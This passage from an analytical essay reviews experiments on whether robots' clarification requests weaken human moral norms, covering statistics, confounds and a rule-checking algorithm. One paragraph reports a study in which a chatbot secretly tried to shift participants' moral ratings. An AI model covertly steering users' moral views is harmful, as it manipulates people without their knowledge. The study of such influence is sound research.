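| Is it permissible? | 2.38 (1.85) | 3.83 (2.38) | 1.45 | 1,069 |

Figures in brackets are standard deviations. Ratings run from 1 (completely impermissible, or certain that the robot would not comply) to 7 (completely permissible, or certain that it would), with a midpoint of 4.

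Before the robot had said anything, people's ratings for compliance were already slightly above the midpoint. They leaned towards thinking that it would destroy a computer if they asked, even though they thought it would probably consider this wrong. Many people presumably expect a robot to do as it is told, and the robot's question strengthened that expectation.

People's own view rose by almost a point and a half but still ended below the midpoint, so on average they still thought that destroying a computer was more wrong than right. But they disagreed a good deal. If their answers had been spread evenly over all seven points of the scale, the standard deviation would have been 2. After the robot's question it was 2.38, which is only possible if answers bunched towards the two ends. It seems more likely, then, that some people moved a long way towards "completely permissible" while others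 hardly moved than that everyone became mildly undecided, as the average of 3.83 might suggest.

Fifty people started the experiment and 47 answered every question, a small sample for Mechanical Turk. Williams and colleagues argued that a Bayesian analysis is still valid with few participants, and their results held up when they varied JASP's default settings. They also thought researchers should avoid using more people than they need, citing evidence that the median Mechanical Turk worker had already taken part in over 300 studies.

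The design's main weakness was that everyone went through the same steps, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Williams and colleagues considered two objections to this. One was that events between the two sets of ratings might have changed people's minds, which is hardly plausible in a four-minute session. The other was that the first set of questions might have made people more responsive to what followed. The researchers answered that those questions deliberately drew attention to the morality of destroying computers but had nothing to do with clarification requests.

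Still, people who rate an act, read a two-line exchange and immediately get the same questions again may well assume the exchange should change their answers. Without a comparison group that read a different exchange, Williams and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from that assumption.

### An order to inspect as the comparison

Jackson and Williams acknowledged the problem later that year. They wrote that the ratings might have risen because of what this particular question implied, because any clarification request would have had the same effect, or because answering twice prompted people to change their answers. To test these explanations separately, they recruited 60 people who had not taken part in any of the laboratory's earlier studies.

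Jackson and Williams used the same introduction and permissibility questions as before but dropped the question about compliance. After the first ratings, 31 people read an exchange in which they told the robot to destroy the computer and it asked, "Should I destroy the one on the left or the one on the right?" The other 29 read the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy."

Both groups then rated destroying a computer again. The inspect group never rated inspecting one. The inspect group's second ratings therefore show how much opinions about destroying a computer change when people answer twice and read a harmless question about which computer to inspect in between. Jackson and Williams could compare that change with the change in the destroy group.

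They compared gain scores, meaning each person's second rating minus their first. As an invented example, suppose the destroy group rose from 3 to 5 on average and the inspect group from 3 to 3.5. The gains would be 2 and 0.5, and neither repetition nor a harmless question could explain the difference of 1.5. In the real data, the destroy group gained more on both questions, with Bayes factors of about 9,398 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for people's own view.

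A drawback of gain scores is that a person who starts at 6 can rise by only one point. Jackson and Williams therefore also ran an analysis of covariance, which predicts each person's second rating from their first and tests whether knowing their group improves the prediction. For the robot's supposed view, the Bayes factor was about 51 for a model that used only the first ratings and about 80,083 for one that also included the group, so the data were about 1,572 times more probable under the second model. For people's own view, the data were 31.5 times more probable when the model included the group.

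Jackson and Williams asked the same people both questions and analysed the answers in the same way, so here the larger Bayes factor does indicate a larger difference relative to the spread of the gains. But the Bayes factors, 9,398 and 107, make the gap look larger than it is. Working backwards from them with JASP's default settings gives differences of very roughly 1.3 standard deviations for the view people attributed to the robot and 0.9 for their own. Even this gap may be partly chance, because the two ratings rose by almost the same amount in the earlier experiment.

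The inspect group makes it hard to attribute the result to repetition alone or to clarification requests in general. But the two groups read different orders as well as different questions, so the order to destroy something might itself have changed people's ratings. Participants were also still imagining a robot rather than interacting with one.

### Videos of a real robot

In their 2019 paper, Jackson and Williams conceded that it was doubtful whether results from written dialogues would hold for realistic interactions. Other researchers had found that people view robots differently depending on whether they read about them, watch them or deal with them in person. The new experiment used videos of Pepper, a 1.2-metre-tall humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics.

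Jackson and Williams recruited 60 people and excluded two who, at the end of the study, could not pick out Pepper from pictures of four robots. That left 29 in each group. Participants read much the same statement about ethical robots as in the written studies. Jackson and Williams wanted them to be thinking about morality before the first ratings, because those ratings would make them think about it before the second.

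In a fifteen-second opening video, a person greets Pepper and asks whether Dan's experiment is still running. Pepper says that it has been running all night and gestures to one of two computers. People in the written studies had only read that the computers were important, and this scene was meant to show it. However, it shows the importance of only one computer, since nobody mentions what the other is doing.

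Participants still thought it was wrong to knock over either one. The 95 percent credible interval for their average first rating was 1.8 to 2.6 for their own view and 2.4 to 3.4 for what they thought the robot's view was. A 95 percent credible interval is a range with a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, given the data and the analyst's prior assumptions. The average first ratings in the earliest experiment, 2.38 and 3.13, fall inside these ranges, although knocking a computer over sounds milder than destroying it.

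A second video, ten seconds long, showed the person asking Pepper either to knock over the computer or to inspect it. Pepper asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. Jackson and Williams had chosen knocking over a computer because people would recognize property damage as wrong, believe Pepper could do it, and probably not find it traumatic to watch. Everyone then gave a second rating of knocking over a computer.

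Ratings again rose more in the knock-over group on both questions, with Bayes factors of 331 for the view people attributed to the robot and 310 for their own. The analysis of covariance favoured including group by factors of 16,511 and 3,737, respectively. Jackson and Williams used two-tailed tests, which allow for the possibility that the robot's question lowers ratings. They found no discernible effect of age or gender.

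This time they also estimated the size of the effect. The knock-over group's average gain was larger than the inspect group's by 1.04 standard deviations for the view people attributed to the robot (95 percent credible interval 0.45 to 1.61) and by 1.03 standard deviations for people's own view (0.49 to 1.60).

If the gains in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 1.04 standard deviations means that the average person in the knock-over group gained more than about 85 percent of the people in the inspect group did. The ends of the interval correspond to about 67 and 95 percent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the difference was not trivial, but 29 people in each group are too few to tell whether it was moderate or very large.

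The Bayes factor for the robot's supposed view was 331, compared with 9,398 in the written study. The observed difference between the groups shrank much less, from about 1.3 standard deviations to about 1.0 by the rough calculation above, and a change of that size could easily be chance. The samples were about the same size, but Bayes factors change steeply with the size of the observed difference.

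### How well the videos replicated the written study

Jackson and Williams also used a replication Bayes factor to test how well the new data matched expectations based on the written study. *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) explains that this measure compares the views of a sceptic, who thinks there is no effect, and a proponent, who has seen the original study. The proponent expects an effect of about the size that study found, with the uncertainty it left. The replication Bayes factor is how many times more probable the new data are on the proponent's view than on the sceptic's.

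Ly and colleagues illustrate it with two experiments on whether great apes anticipate that someone will act on a false belief. In the first, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the place where the person wrongly believed an object to be. The Bayes factor for anticipation over random looking is only 1.15, which is almost no evidence. In the second, 17 of 22 apes looked there first. That result gives a factor of about 7 when analysed alone with the same starting assumptions. The factor is about 16 for a proponent who had already seen the first experiment and therefore expected more than half the apes to look there first.

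The proponent gets a higher figure from the same 22 apes because the proponent's prediction was more specific and the data matched it. Multiplying the first factor by the replication factor gives about 19, which is also what Ly and colleagues get by analysing all 52 looks together.

For the robot videos, the replication Bayes factors were 1,774 for the robot's supposed view and 2,104 for people's own view. As with the apes, these are higher than the default values (331 and 310) because JASP's default hypothesis allows for effects in either direction and gives a good deal of weight to small ones, whereas someone who had seen the written study would have predicted a large difference in one direction.

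Multiplying the factors from the written study and the videos in the same way gives roughly 17 million for the robot's supposed view and 225,000 for people's own. This assumes that the two experiments measured the same effect, which is questionable, but the figures are so large that chance is not a serious explanation for the difference between the groups. They don't show what caused the difference. Both experiments compared an order to do damage with an order to inspect, so any fault in that comparison would affect both equally.

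Jackson and Williams did not consider the video experiment a direct replication. It replaced text with video and an unspecified robot with Pepper, and participants watched somebody else give the order instead of imagining that they gave it themselves. The person in the video also seemed to know the robot, perhaps as a labmate, whereas participants in the text experiment had no history with the robot.

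Jackson and Williams compared the gains across the two experiments to see whether these changes mattered. For the harmful-order groups, the Bayes factor for a difference was 0.3 on both questions, meaning the data were about 3.3 times as probable if the change of format made no difference. For the inspect groups, the factors were 0.35 for the view people attributed to the robot and 0.94 for their own. A factor of 0.94 is almost no evidence either way, and the others are fairly weak evidence of no difference.

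In *Toward Morally Sensitive Robotic Communication*, Jackson concluded from the video experiment that the results hold for observers as well as for people talking to the robot, and that they are "somewhat robust to social distance." The paper on the experiment is more cautious, calling the similarity between observers and participants preliminary evidence that needs further research. That caution seems right, because all the changes from the written studies were made at once, so one might have strengthened the effect while another weakened it. Participants in the written studies also only imagined talking to the robot.

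Jackson's doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence* (2022), presents the inspect comparison and the videos as a pair and leaves out the experiment that had no comparison group. This omission loses little except the question about compliance. Jackson also suggests taking the first ratings after the person's order but before the robot's question, so that the order could not explain any change between the two sets of ratings.

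### A question compared with a refusal

The cash-box experiment instead showed everybody the same order. Jackson and Williams designed it mainly to test their remedy, and their new software produced the refusal. The results already appear in the 2020 preprint of *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*.

In the video, a person walks into an office, greets Pepper and learns from it that nobody else has arrived. The person sits down at a desk, says that anyone working alone deserves a bonus, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether the person wants it to steal the green cash box or the red one. In the other, Pepper says that it cannot steal the green one because "'steal' is forbidden action," and then says the same about the red one.

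Both replies were real output from the older and newer software, including the awkward grammar. Jackson and Williams used scripted videos partly because they could not ethically require people to ask a robot for something they believed was immoral. Of the 81 participants, one failed the check at the end, leaving 80.

This design removes the difference between the orders, but unlike the earlier experiments, it didn't record what participants thought beforehand. They gave their ratings only once, on sliding scales after the video. If the people who saw the question were more lenient than those who saw the refusal, the question might have made the first group more lenient, the refusal might have made the second group stricter, or both. Jackson and Williams allow for this when they conclude that their method reinforced the norm against stealing "or at least avoided weakening" it. The rises in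 the earlier experiments suggest that the question caused some of the difference, but the cash-box experiment can't show how much.

People who saw the refusal were much less inclined to think that the robot would consider the theft permissible than people who saw the which-one question. The evidence for this difference is very strong, with a Bayes factor of 12,924. The difference is not surprising, because the robot had just told viewers of the refusal that stealing was forbidden, but it confirms that they believed the robot and that viewers of the which-one question formed a different impression of a robot with the same rule.

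The more informative result is that people who saw the refusal themselves rated the theft as less permissible, but the Bayes factor was only 18.7. A sceptic who gave the hypothesis a 10 percent chance beforehand should raise that to about 68 percent. The test was also one-tailed, so it considered only differences in the predicted direction. This roughly doubles the Bayes factor when a result clearly goes the predicted way. A two-tailed test, like the one in the 2019 experiment, would have given a Bayes factor of about 9, which would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 51 percent.

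Assuming two groups of 40 and JASP's default settings, the Bayes factors correspond to differences of roughly 1.1 standard deviations in the view people attributed to the robot and 0.6 in their own view. The 0.6 is lower than the 1.03 found with the earlier videos, which may be because both groups now heard the same order, or because people's views on theft are harder to change than their views on toppling a computer. The two figures also aren't strictly comparable, since one is a difference in gains and the other a difference in single ratings.

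Participants also rated the robot's intelligence, using five questions from the Godspeed series, a standard set of questionnaires about robots. They rated the robot that refused as more intelligent, with a Bayes factor of 798, even though its reply was long, repetitive and ungrammatical. Some of this difference may reflect moral approval, because the five questions cover whether the robot seems responsible and sensible as well as intelligent.

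People also found the refusal more appropriate than the question, with a factor of 7,691. So viewers of the which-one question tended to think less of the robot's reply, yet as a group they were more lenient about the theft. It would be odd for someone to disapprove of the reply and also take moral guidance from it. The lenient viewers may have been different people from the disapproving ones, but we can't tell from the group averages.

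The video with the which-one question ended before any later refusal, so the experiment compares a robot that has refused with one that hasn't yet had the chance. In the journal article, Jackson and Williams argue that even if a later refusal removed the moral difference between the groups, refusing at once would still shorten the conversation by two turns, which they expect would make the robot seem more intelligent and less frustrating. They also say it would be straightforward to modify the experiment to test this.

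## Why people's own judgement moved

People in these experiments rated destroying a computer as more acceptable after the robot asked which one to destroy, even though it never said that destroying one was acceptable. Grice's account helps explain why their view of the robot changed, but not why their own judgement of the act did.

### Robots as community members

Jackson and Williams give their fullest explanation in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, a 2019 workshop paper. They argue that people see talking robots as social agents, and they cite research in which people were polite to computers, behaved socially towards Roomba vacuum cleaners and treated robots as part of their own group. They also argue that people see talking robots as moral agents, expecting them to follow moral norms and blaming them when they don't. The argument depends only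 on how people see the robot, not on whether it really is a social or moral agent.

Most machines don't have both a moral and a social role. People expect a self-driving car to make moral choices, but they don't treat it as company. If every self-driving car kept the same distance from the car ahead, human drivers might start to do the same, though Jackson and Williams call such influence passive and incidental. Kismet, an expressive robot at MIT, is social but can do almost nothing that would count as right or wrong. A talking robot that can also act has both roles, so people count it among the community members who create, shape and enforce norms. If a colleague asked which computer to smash, a newcomer to the laboratory might conclude that smashing computers was less serious there than they had thought. The robot's question would influence people in much the same way.

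The contrast with cars is less clear than this suggests. Jackson and Williams think social robots can influence norms actively and on purpose, but the older DIARC software no more asked its question on purpose than a car keeps its distance on purpose. The explanation therefore depends on people misreading the question as a sign of what the robot is willing to do. If they did, the participants who changed their minds most about the robot should also have changed their own views most. The papers analyse these two ratings separately, but the researchers put their data online, so this would be easy to check. A correlation wouldn't settle the matter, because some participants may have given higher answers to everything the second time.

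*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, a 2025 paper by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, describes two other theories of what people take robots to be. One is that people put robots in a new category, separate from both living agents and ordinary machines. The other is that people see social robots as interactive depictions of social agents. Hanson and colleagues, some of whom work in Williams's department, still cite the 2018 and 2019 experiments as evidence that robots can weaken norms. But they point out that all these theories predict that robots will be unusually persuasive, so evidence that robots persuade people doesn't favour the community explanation over the others.

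It is also unclear how many people see robots as moral agents. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, asked 555 people to judge an assistant who advises a repairman on whether to divert a runaway train, which would kill one miner and save four. The assistant was a robot for 370 of them and, when explaining their answers, 38.9 percent of this group rejected the idea that a robot could meaningfully be blamed. Starr and colleagues excluded them, and others who rejected the study's premises, from the main analysis. The remaining participants blamed robot advisers more than human ones but placed less moral trust in them (3.7 against 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 7).

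So a large minority don't see robots as the explanation requires, and many of the rest might hesitate to take moral guidance from one. The explanation could still be right, since people can pick up norms from colleagues they don't much trust. If people who think of robots as moral agents changed their judgements a lot and the others hardly changed theirs, that might even account for the wide spread of answers in the first experiment. This is untested, because nobody asked those participants whether they would blame a robot.

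### Evidence that machines sway moral judgement

Several recent studies have found that machines can change people's moral judgements, though mostly by giving advice or arguing. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their adviser recommended, in writing, the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer (49 percent), as did 10 of the 21 with a human one (48 percent).

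The near-tie is weak evidence, because the groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet also received advice, so we don't know how many would have changed their answer just because they were asked again. Still, the study gives no sign that a robot's moral advice influences people much less than a person's does.

Reasons may also affect how much people conform. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a group that saw an AI's reasoning did not differ detectably in conformity from the human comparison group, but a group that saw an AI without the reasoning differed from both. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found substantial changes in moral judgement after people read counterarguments from a language model, but had no group that received them from a person. A robot that asks "the left one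 or the right one?" gives no advice or reasons, so these results show only that people are open to moral influence from machines in general.

*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) looked at disagreement instead. People matched images with keywords and could change their answers when one or both of two robots disagreed with them. They changed their answers in 22.7 percent of cases when both robots disagreed, but in only 1 to 3 percent when one did. The lower figure seems to be evidence against a single robot having much influence, but in those cases the other robot agreed with the participant, and participants in the clarification experiments had no such ally.

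The strongest recent evidence that a short conversation can shift moral ratings comes from a chatbot study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In it, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating, and four with one that kept to neutral topics. When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings didn't change significantly after the neutral conversations.

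The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, which could also explain the shift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the cause.

A chatbot that tried to make people more lenient over a whole conversation moved their ratings by half a point on a nine-point scale. In the first robot experiment, people's own ratings rose by almost a point and a half on a seven-point scale after a two-line exchange. The comparison is rough because the acts and participants were different, but it would be surprising if a robot's question were so much more persuasive than an argument. Something besides a change in moral views probably contributed to the larger figure.

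### A robot's moral message and what people did

Wen, Kim and colleagues measured behaviour instead of opinions in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. They asked 119 people to count the words "a," "an" and "the" in pages from a book, showed them a video of a small humanoid robot, and had them count again. The robot told some participants that they had an obligation to provide good data in return for their payment, and told others that a good paid research participant provides good data. Half of the participants then spent at least six minutes writing about what the robot had said and how convincing they found it.

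People who wrote about the message made 3.6 fewer errors on average in the second count, while people who went straight on to it made only 0.2 fewer. The data were about 35 times more probable if the writing exercise had an effect than if it had none, and about five times more probable if the robot's wording made no difference than if it did.

A robot's explicit moral message had almost no effect on people who weren't given time to think about it. The experiment can't show whether the message affected those who were given time, because every participant heard it. Six minutes of writing about the task might have made them more careful whatever the robot had said.

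Wen and colleagues ran this study because, in earlier work, a robot's message about people's role had improved their performance only when they filled in a questionnaire just before the task, perhaps because the questionnaire made them reflect. Answering questions could also have made people reflect in the clarification experiments, where they answered moral questions immediately after the robot spoke. Someone who hears a robot ask a clarifying question in ordinary life gets no questionnaire and might give the robot's question much less thought.

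### The person's order and the repetition

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's order, rather than the robot's reply, could have raised the ratings in their video experiment. The same is true of their 2018 written experiment, because the inspect group's order was harmless in both experiments.

The community explanation also suggests that the request itself may have moved people's judgement. If a norm weakens when a member of the community seems ready to break it, then a person who says "Please knock over the computer" should weaken it at least as much as a robot that asks which one, since the person is certainly a member of the community and has proposed the act outright. In the videos, the person also seemed to belong in the laboratory, so viewers may have assumed that the person had some authority over the equipment. In the written experiments, participants imagined giving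 the order themselves, which may have inclined them to find the act more acceptable.

The person's order is a less convincing explanation for the change in the view people attributed to the robot, because people learn little about the robot from it. Quite possibly, the robot's question changed what people thought of the robot, while the person's order changed what they thought of the act.

Jackson and Williams also suggest that repeated exposure to the idea of knocking over a computer might have raised the ratings. Both groups rated the act twice, so the questionnaires exposed them to it equally. But the knock-over group also heard the act mentioned twice in the video, once by the person and once by the robot.

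The cash-box experiment counts against this explanation. The refusal in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* contains the word "steal" four times and the which-one question contains it twice, yet the people who heard the refusal were stricter about theft. If hearing an act named made it seem more acceptable, they should have been less strict. The word "forbidden" could have outweighed the repetition, but then the repetition can't have had much effect.

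### Facts that people may have inferred

A person can also rate an act as more permissible because they have changed their mind about the facts, without changing any moral view. The written experiments described the computers as important laboratory equipment. Someone who then heard a robot ask which one to destroy might have concluded that they weren't important after all, or that the robot's creator had a good reason for allowing it to destroy computers. Jackson and Williams raise both possibilities. In either case, the person may still believe just as firmly that nobody should destroy important equipment without a good reason.

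An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a participant would rate destroying a valuable computer at 1.5 and destroying a worthless one at 6. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that the computers are worthless, the average of the two ratings, weighted by probability, is 1.95. If the robot's question raises that chance to 40 percent, the average rises by 1.35 points to 3.3. This is close to the rise in the first experiment, even though the norm hasn't changed.

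The videos gave people some reason to trust the robot on the facts, because Pepper had just explained which computer was running Dan's experiment and so seemed to know what the machines were for. People had less to infer about the theft, because the word "steal" already implies that the cash box belongs to someone else. People's own views differed less between groups in the cash-box experiment than in the videos about computers, as expected if inferred facts explained part of the earlier result. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

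The distinction affects how far the harm could spread. Someone whose norm has weakened might treat other computers differently, while someone who only thinks that two particular computers are junk has no reason to. Even that factual mistake could do damage if someone acted on it and broke a machine that other people needed. Jackson and Williams suggest interviewing people who have met the robot in person to find out what they inferred. A simpler test would be to ask participants how important the computers are and to have them rate the destruction of a computer in another building.

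### Guessing what the study wanted

Participants in experiments sometimes work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Jackson and Williams added the inspect group partly to guard against this.

The inspect group solves only part of the problem. Its members read an exchange about inspecting a computer, which didn't suggest that they should change their answers about destroying one. The destroy group got a much stronger hint to change theirs, because the exchange they read was about the act they had just rated.

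Participants trying to be helpful could easily have guessed that the robot's question was meant to reveal its morals, and so given a higher rating for how permissible the robot would find the act. It is less clear how such a guess would have affected their own view. The introduction had told everyone that robots should behave ethically, so participants who wanted to please the researchers might have rated the act as less permissible, not more. Guessing therefore seems to explain the change in the robot's supposed view better than the change in people's own.

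Participants in the cash-box experiment had no earlier answers to adjust, but some of those who heard the refusal may have just repeated that stealing was forbidden. Asking people at the end what they thought the study was about would have helped in all four experiments.

### What each design can separate

The table shows which alternatives each design can rule out as the cause of the difference in people's own ratings.

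| Alternative explanation | First experiment, 2018 | Inspect comparisons, 2018 and 2019 | Cash-box experiment, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering the same questions twice | No | Yes | Yes |
| The person's order | No | No | Yes |
| Hearing the act named more often | No | No | Largely |
| A fact inferred from the robot's reply | No | No | No |
| Guessing what the study wanted | No | Partly | Partly |
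| A refusal that made people stricter | Does not arise | Does not arise | No |

The cash-box experiment shows that the robot's reply matters, because everyone heard the same order. Even combined with the rises in the earlier experiments, this doesn't prove that the question weakens the norm, because all four experiments are also consistent with the question having no effect on people's own views.

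Suppose people start at 2 on the scale, the person's order raises the rating to 3, the robot's question leaves it there, and a refusal brings it back to 2. The earlier experiments would show a one-point rise after a harmful order and a question, and the cash-box experiment would show a one-point gap between the question and the refusal. Now suppose instead that the order has no effect, the question raises the rating from 2 to 3, and a refusal leaves it at 2. Both kinds of experiment would give the same results.

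A designer would have reason to prefer the refusal in either case. But if the human's order weakened the norm, the robot's fault was failing to object, and any other reply that didn't object might have been just as bad. The title *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* would then be misleading, since the robot would only have let it happen.

### The missing conditions

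The most useful addition would be a group that hears the order but no reply. The video could stop before the robot speaks, which would be better than showing a silent robot because people might take silence for consent. In the example above, this group's average rating would be 3 if the order alone caused the shift and 2 if the question alone did. A rating in between would mean that both contributed.

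Such an experiment would need more people than any of the four experiments had. In the cash-box experiment, people's own views differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations between groups. With a two-tailed test at the 5 percent level, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size takes about 44 people in each group. If the question and the refusal each accounted for half of the difference, each effect would be about 0.3 standard deviations, and the same chance of detecting it would take about 175 people in each group.

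The study also had no condition in which a human asked the same question, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that they have no data on whether a person would have had more or less influence than the robot. If people react to the robot as a member of the community, a human assistant who asks which computer to knock over should have at least a similar effect. The cadets' similar responses to human and robot advisers mildly support this prediction, although the cadets were responding to advice rather than a question. Jackson and Williams also claim that robots influence morality more profoundly than other technologies do. Testing that claim would require comparing the robot with another technology, such as a voice assistant or text on a screen, that asks the same question.

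None of the four experiments followed up with participants later. Jackson and Williams ask whether the robot's influence lasts or ends as soon as people leave the room, and the evidence from research on advice and argument is mixed. The chatbot's effect was still present after two weeks. But when Tossell and colleagues gave the cadets a second recommendation, to protect civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. If a robot's question does shift people's views, one clear objection from a colleague might shift them back.

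The experiments also measured only what people said. Jackson and Williams note that their findings would be much more worrying if a robot's question changed what people did. Behaviour may not follow ratings, and one kind of moral rating may not follow another. In the chatbot study, people who came to see an act as less immoral did not significantly reduce the punishment they thought it deserved. Researchers can't ask participants to destroy laboratory equipment, but they could watch for smaller breaches of the same norm. After the cash-box video, for instance, participants could do a short paid task that let them claim a bonus they hadn't earned.

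## Checking every interpretation before asking

Whatever made people's ratings rise, the robot's question was a mistake because the robot had no use for the answer. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* addresses this by having the software check whether an answer would be useful before the robot speaks. The software tests every interpretation left open by reference resolution against the robot's rules and abilities, then chooses whether to ask, act or refuse.

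This changes one point in the older pipeline, where the robot immediately asked a question if an order had two candidate interpretations. The earlier steps are unchanged, and an order with a single candidate still goes directly to the Goal Manager.

### The algorithm line by line

Jackson and Williams set out the method in 27 lines of pseudocode, as a procedure called Clarify. It takes the speaker, s, and a set of interpretations, I, which must have more than one member. Each interpretation contains only the action, such as did(self, destroy(notebook1)). The software has already removed the outer part of the formula, want(human, ...), because the moral check applies to what the robot would do, not to what the person wants.

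1. Clarify creates three empty lists, for acceptable interpretations, rejected interpretations, and reasons for rejection (lines 3 to 5).
2. For each interpretation, it copies the robot's knowledge and its model of the world, so that trying out an action has no real consequences (line 7).
3. It simulates the interpretation inside the copy and collects any reasons why it would fail (line 8).
4. If there are no such reasons, it adds the interpretation to the acceptable list. Otherwise it adds the interpretation to the rejected list and records the reasons (lines 9 to 14).
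5. After testing every interpretation, it counts the acceptable ones and chooses the robot's response (lines 16 to 27).

Most of the checking happens in a simulation, where the Goal Manager treats the interpretation much as it would a real order. It looks for an action, or a sequence of them, whose listed effects include the goal, runs the moral check, and confirms that the starting conditions hold as far as the robot can tell. If the action passes, the software assumes the robot would succeed at it. Jackson and Williams describe this as a simulation of causal reasoning, not of physics. It can show that the robot isn't allowed to destroy a notebook, or doesn't know how to, but not that the robot would fall over on the way to the notebook.

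The simulation therefore catches a bad result only if someone has listed it both as an effect of the action and as forbidden. In the demonstration, the robot is not allowed to get the fragile vase, perhaps because nobody could trust it to move the vase without breaking it. The programmers had entered "having got this vase" as a forbidden state, so the software did not have to work out the rule from the vase's fragility.

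The number of acceptable interpretations determines the response.

| Acceptable interpretations | What the robot says, according to the pseudocode | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | That it believes it cannot do any of them, with a reason for each | Waits |
| One | That it assumes the speaker meant this one | Starts on it |
| Two or more | That it wants to know which of the acceptable ones the speaker meant | Waits for an answer |

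When no interpretation is acceptable, Clarify builds the explanation by pairing the first rejected action with the first reason, the second with the second, and so on (line 18). This works if each action has exactly one reason. If the green notebook were both forbidden and out of reach, the red notebook would be paired with the green notebook's second reason. A working program would need to keep each action's reasons together. This is easy to do, but the pseudocode doesn't include it.

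### Two notebooks, two vases and a mug

The simulated robot from the earlier demonstration has two notebooks, two vases and a mug in front of it. Nothing in the room or the conversation makes one notebook or vase more likely than the other to be the one a person means. The robot is not allowed to destroy anything or get the fragile vase. If a person says "Get the mug," the request has only one interpretation, so Clarify doesn't run. The robot says "Okay" and gets the mug.

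Both interpretations of "Get the notebook" pass the simulation, so the robot asks, "Do you mean that you want me to get the green notebook," and offers the red one as the alternative. The older software would have asked much the same question. The question still implies that the robot is willing to get a notebook, which is true in this case.

"Destroy the notebook" also has two interpretations, and both fail. The robot replies that it believes it cannot destroy the green notebook "because destroy is forbidden action," says the same of the red one, and then waits without acting. Jackson and Williams regard this reply as an implicit request for clarification, because the person can respond with a different order. "Destroy the vase" gets an equivalent reply.

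"Get the vase" could refer to either vase, but only one interpretation is acceptable. The robot says, "I am assuming you want me to get the plastic vase." It adds, "I cannot get the fragile vase because it requires a forbidden state," and goes to get the plastic one.

That second sentence isn't in the pseudocode. When one interpretation is acceptable, the robot states its assumption and adopts the goal (lines 22 to 24) without using the list of reasons. A robot that followed the pseudocode exactly would bring the plastic vase without mentioning that it had ruled out the other one, so the working system must have done something more.

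The robot is also designed not to mention an unacceptable interpretation when several others are acceptable. Suppose the room also contained a steel vase, which the robot was allowed to carry. "Get the vase" would now have three interpretations, two of them acceptable, and the robot would ask only whether the person wanted the plastic vase or the steel one. This question isn't misleading, since the robot would get either. But adding the steel vase makes the robot say less about what it won't do. Someone who wanted the fragile vase would learn about the rule only if they insisted on that vase, because their order would then have one interpretation and the robot would refuse it.

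This hardly matters with vases. But suppose an office robot hears "Shred the file," which could mean either of two old drafts or a file that a court has ordered the office to keep. The robot would ask which draft, and a person who had meant the file under court order would see no sign that the robot objected. Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, write that robots need to communicate "clearly, thoroughly, and proactively" about impermissible commands. By that standard, asking only about the drafts is not enough. The robot could add that it cannot shred the file under court order, but this would make its question longer and might bring up a wrong that the person had never considered.

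The cash-box experiment tested only the reply the robot gives when no interpretation is acceptable, so it provides no evidence about how people respond to the robot's stated assumption or its shortened list of options.

### Assuming that people mean well

When only one interpretation is acceptable, the robot acts on it without waiting for an answer. Jackson and Williams describe this as giving people the benefit of the doubt. They accept that people don't always deserve it, and cite observations of children abusing robots unprompted. Such abuse could well include malicious orders. But giving people the benefit of the doubt can't lead the robot to obey such an order, because the interpretation it acts on has passed the moral check. If someone wanted the robot to drop the fragile vase, it would drop a plastic one instead.

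The assumption can still lead the robot to run the wrong errand. People who mean well will avoid asking for something forbidden only if they know it is forbidden. Nearly everyone knows that stealing is wrong, but a visitor cannot know that this robot is forbidden to carry a particular vase. The robot therefore cannot use the rule to infer which vase the visitor meant. If the two vases were equally likely before the check, they are equally likely after it, and the robot will bring the wrong one half the time.

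The more candidates there are, the less likely the robot is to be right in assuming the acceptable one. If one interpretation is acceptable, n are not, and all are equally likely, the robot guesses right with a probability of 1/(n + 1). That is 33 percent when it has ruled out two and about 5 percent when it has ruled out twenty. Jackson and Williams say the assumption may make less sense when there are tens of impermissible interpretations and only one good one, an edge case their method doesn't yet handle. The risk also depends on whether the speaker knows the rule. The assumption is fairly safe even with twenty candidates if the speaker knows it, but poor with only two if the speaker doesn't.

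Assuming good faith helps even less when the obstacle is practical. Clarify treats an interpretation that the robot can't carry out the same way as one that it isn't permitted to carry out. Suppose the robot knows of two mugs, one of them in a locked cupboard. A well-meaning person who doesn't know about the lock could easily want that mug. Jackson and Williams expect that checking feasibility will speed up joint work and make robots seem more competent. That seems likely when the robot rules out options that nobody wanted, but less likely when it rules out the mug the person wanted and brings the other one.

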